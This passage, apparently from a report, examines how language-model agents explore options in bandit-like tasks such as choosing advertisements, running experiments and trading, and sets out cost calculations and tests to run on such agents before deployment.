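| Running experiments | Moderate to high | Often tens of tests | Hours to weeks | A familiar material may look better than it is |
| Choosing advertisements | Very high | Thousands or millions of views | Seconds for a click, days for a sale | Attractive wording may not sell |
| Trading | Very high | Many trades in a changing market | Hours to months | A recent rise may look like a trend |

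Exploration is harder when results are noisy, because the agent can't tell from one result which option is better. It is more valuable when the agent faces the same choice many times, because the agent can use what it learned in each later choice, but an agent that settles on the wrong option also repeats the loss each time. When feedback is delayed, the agent has fewer chances to correct itself. Misleading information can stop it from trying the best option at all.

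Fixing code against tests is therefore the task least like a bandit problem, so bandit failures are weak evidence about it. Advertising, experiments and trading are much more like bandit problems. In Wellocate, the simulated protein search, several models wasted much of a small budget on repeated tests.

In the futures experiments, some agents trusted misleading evidence. Before the staking rounds, agents could see how their predictions scored on a practice year in which the usual patterns happened to reverse. In the experiments where agents chose their own stakes, 8 of 64 reversed their predictions to match that year. Their stakes on the reversed predictions lost money 24 times out of 25, while the agents' other stakes lost money 16 times out of 714. Most agents avoided this mistake, but nothing in their design prevented it.

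Barton and colleagues' second group of agents, which traded mostly with practice money at live prices, made a similar mistake. Like Greedy, they favored whatever had done well so far. They opened positions in assets that had risen by more than 0.75% in the past hour about 2.5 times as often as the availability of such assets would predict. The assets they chose had gained an average of 1.4% in the previous four hours but showed no measurable gain in the next four.

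They also used similar leverage in calm and volatile markets. Leverage is the size of a position relative to the money behind it, and when it is high, a small price move can use up that money and force the position to close. Median leverage was 5 at every level of volatility, although prices moved 5.7 times as much in the most volatile sixth of cases as in the calmest. The share of forced closures rose from 0.7% in the calmest sixth to 4.3% in the most volatile. The models weren't wholly responsible for this, because the agents' leverage largely followed the risk setting their users chose.

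Poor trading results alone are weak evidence of poor exploration. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 market situations with three models and found that none chose measurably better than the others. When the models were required to open a position, their choices were no better than chance. If nothing in the available data predicts the next price move, an agent won't find a profitable option by exploring more. Ignoring volatility is a clearer fault because an agent can observe volatility and reduce its position without predicting the price's direction.

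### Choosing between two advertisements

Suppose a website has two advertisements, one that gets a click from 2.5% of viewers and another that gets a click from 2.0%. An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.025 \times 0.975 + 0.020 \times 0.980}{0.005^2} \approx 13{,}800$$

views of each, or roughly 14,000. The number is so large because clicks are rare and the difference is small. After 1,000 views of each advertisement, the worse one is ahead about one time in five. After 14,000, it is ahead about one time in 400.

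Asking a language model which advertisement to show at every view takes 28,000 calls over the test. If the prompt lists the whole history at ten tokens per view, the last prompt contains about 280,000 tokens and all the prompts together contain almost four billion. Summarizing the history makes the prompts short, but then the model bases each choice on four numbers, the views and clicks of each advertisement, and Thompson sampling can do this in a few lines of code.

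The calls may also cost more than they could possibly earn. If a click is worth 50 cents, the better advertisement earns

$$0.005 \times \$0.50 = \$0.0025$$

more per view than the worse one. At any price above a quarter of a cent per call, the website would lose money even if the model always picked the better advertisement and the alternative was to show only the worse one.

The other way is to ask the model once to set up a bandit algorithm. If that session costs $5, it costs $5 whether the campaign gets a thousand views or a million. Exploration also costs little. Showing the worse advertisement 14,000 times loses about 70 clicks, worth $35, and a bandit algorithm can reduce this loss by moving views to the better advertisement as evidence accumulates. By contrast, getting stuck on the worse advertisement for a million views loses 5,000 clicks, worth $2,500. If a model did this in 10%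 of campaigns, the average loss would be $250 per campaign.

Calling the model for each view could be worth the cost if the model inferred something from that view that a cheaper method would miss, such as what a reader's message implies about their needs. Often, one call per web page or advertisement would be enough, because a program can store the answer and reuse it. A model can also suggest what to test. In *A/B Agent* (2026), an agent proposes changes to a recommendation system, and the choice between them depends on the results of an ordinary experiment with live users.

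In *AlphaForgeBench*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) tested both ways of using a model in trading. In one experiment, models decided each day whether to buy, hold or sell bitcoin. Even at temperature 0, pairs of Gemini 3 Pro runs made the same decision only 36% to 48% of the time, compared with 33% for choosing uniformly at random. One of Gemini 3 Pro's five runs lost nearly half its money, while the others stayed close to break-even. Gemini 3 Flash was much more consistent, with runs agreeing 85% of the time.

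In the main experiment, the models wrote trading programs instead. Over 96% of the programs ran successfully, and a given program always makes the same decisions on the same data. A person can also read a program, test it on old data and know what it will do next. These results don't show that writing code is more profitable, because the two experiments used different tasks and periods. Inconsistency isn't always a fault either, since Thompson sampling also makes different choices in different runs.

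### Tests to run before deployment

Running a simple scripted rule on the same task would show whether an agent costs more than ordinary code and does worse. The rule should use only information the agent also has, and the tester should choose it before seeing any results. The rule could be UCB for choosing advertisements, or reordering whatever sold for running a shop. Simpler methods also helped agents in the futures experiments, where Opus 5.5 returned 22.7% when told to weight its chosen data equally and 17.6% when told to use a more complex method.

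Repeated runs would show whether an agent did well by luck. Only four of the fifteen models in *Business Arena* kept their starting capital in all ten runs. The number of runs needed depends on the question. An agent that never fails in thirty runs could still have a failure rate of almost 10%. Distinguishing a 56% success rate from a 50% one takes about 1,100 runs of each agent, by the same calculation as for the advertisements.

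Testers should record an agent's success rate as well as its consistency. In Xu and colleagues' recovery experiment, separate trials with Luna agreed 85.4% of the time on which methods were best, but only because every method failed in all the matching trials. Two methods with success rates of 90% and 80% also produce the same pattern of winners as two with rates of 20% and 10%, so you can't tell from the winners alone whether either method works.

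A tester could catch an agent settling too early by counting the options it drops after one or two poor results and never retries. UCB's count on the same problem is a useful baseline, because a good algorithm also stops trying clearly bad options. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that models rarely rechecked the other arm in two-armed bandits, and that raising the temperature mostly changed how their behavior looked without producing real exploration. The tester should therefore check whether the agent returns to options it has little evidence about, in addition to counting how many different actions it tries.

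Swapping the names of two options while leaving their results unchanged would show whether an agent chooses by name rather than by results. Names often carry information, so it is reasonable for them to affect early choices, but their effect should shrink as results accumulate. If the agent still prefers the same name after hundreds of results favor the other option, it isn't learning from its rewards. Changing the order of the options would show whether it prefers whichever comes first.

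Finally, a report of the harness, the software around the model, would help readers spot results that depend on it. Barton and colleagues' agents saw a list of the three assets that had risen most, and similar lists for the largest falls and the highest trading volume. They chose the third-biggest riser 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which that list left out. In one 48-hour period, a software limit also left 24 of 35 new positions without the automatic exit orders meant to protect them. The report should include what the model could see, what it kept in memory, which tools it had, how often those tools failed, and which decisions code made for it. A tester who changes any of these should run the other tests again, because the earlier results came from a different agent.
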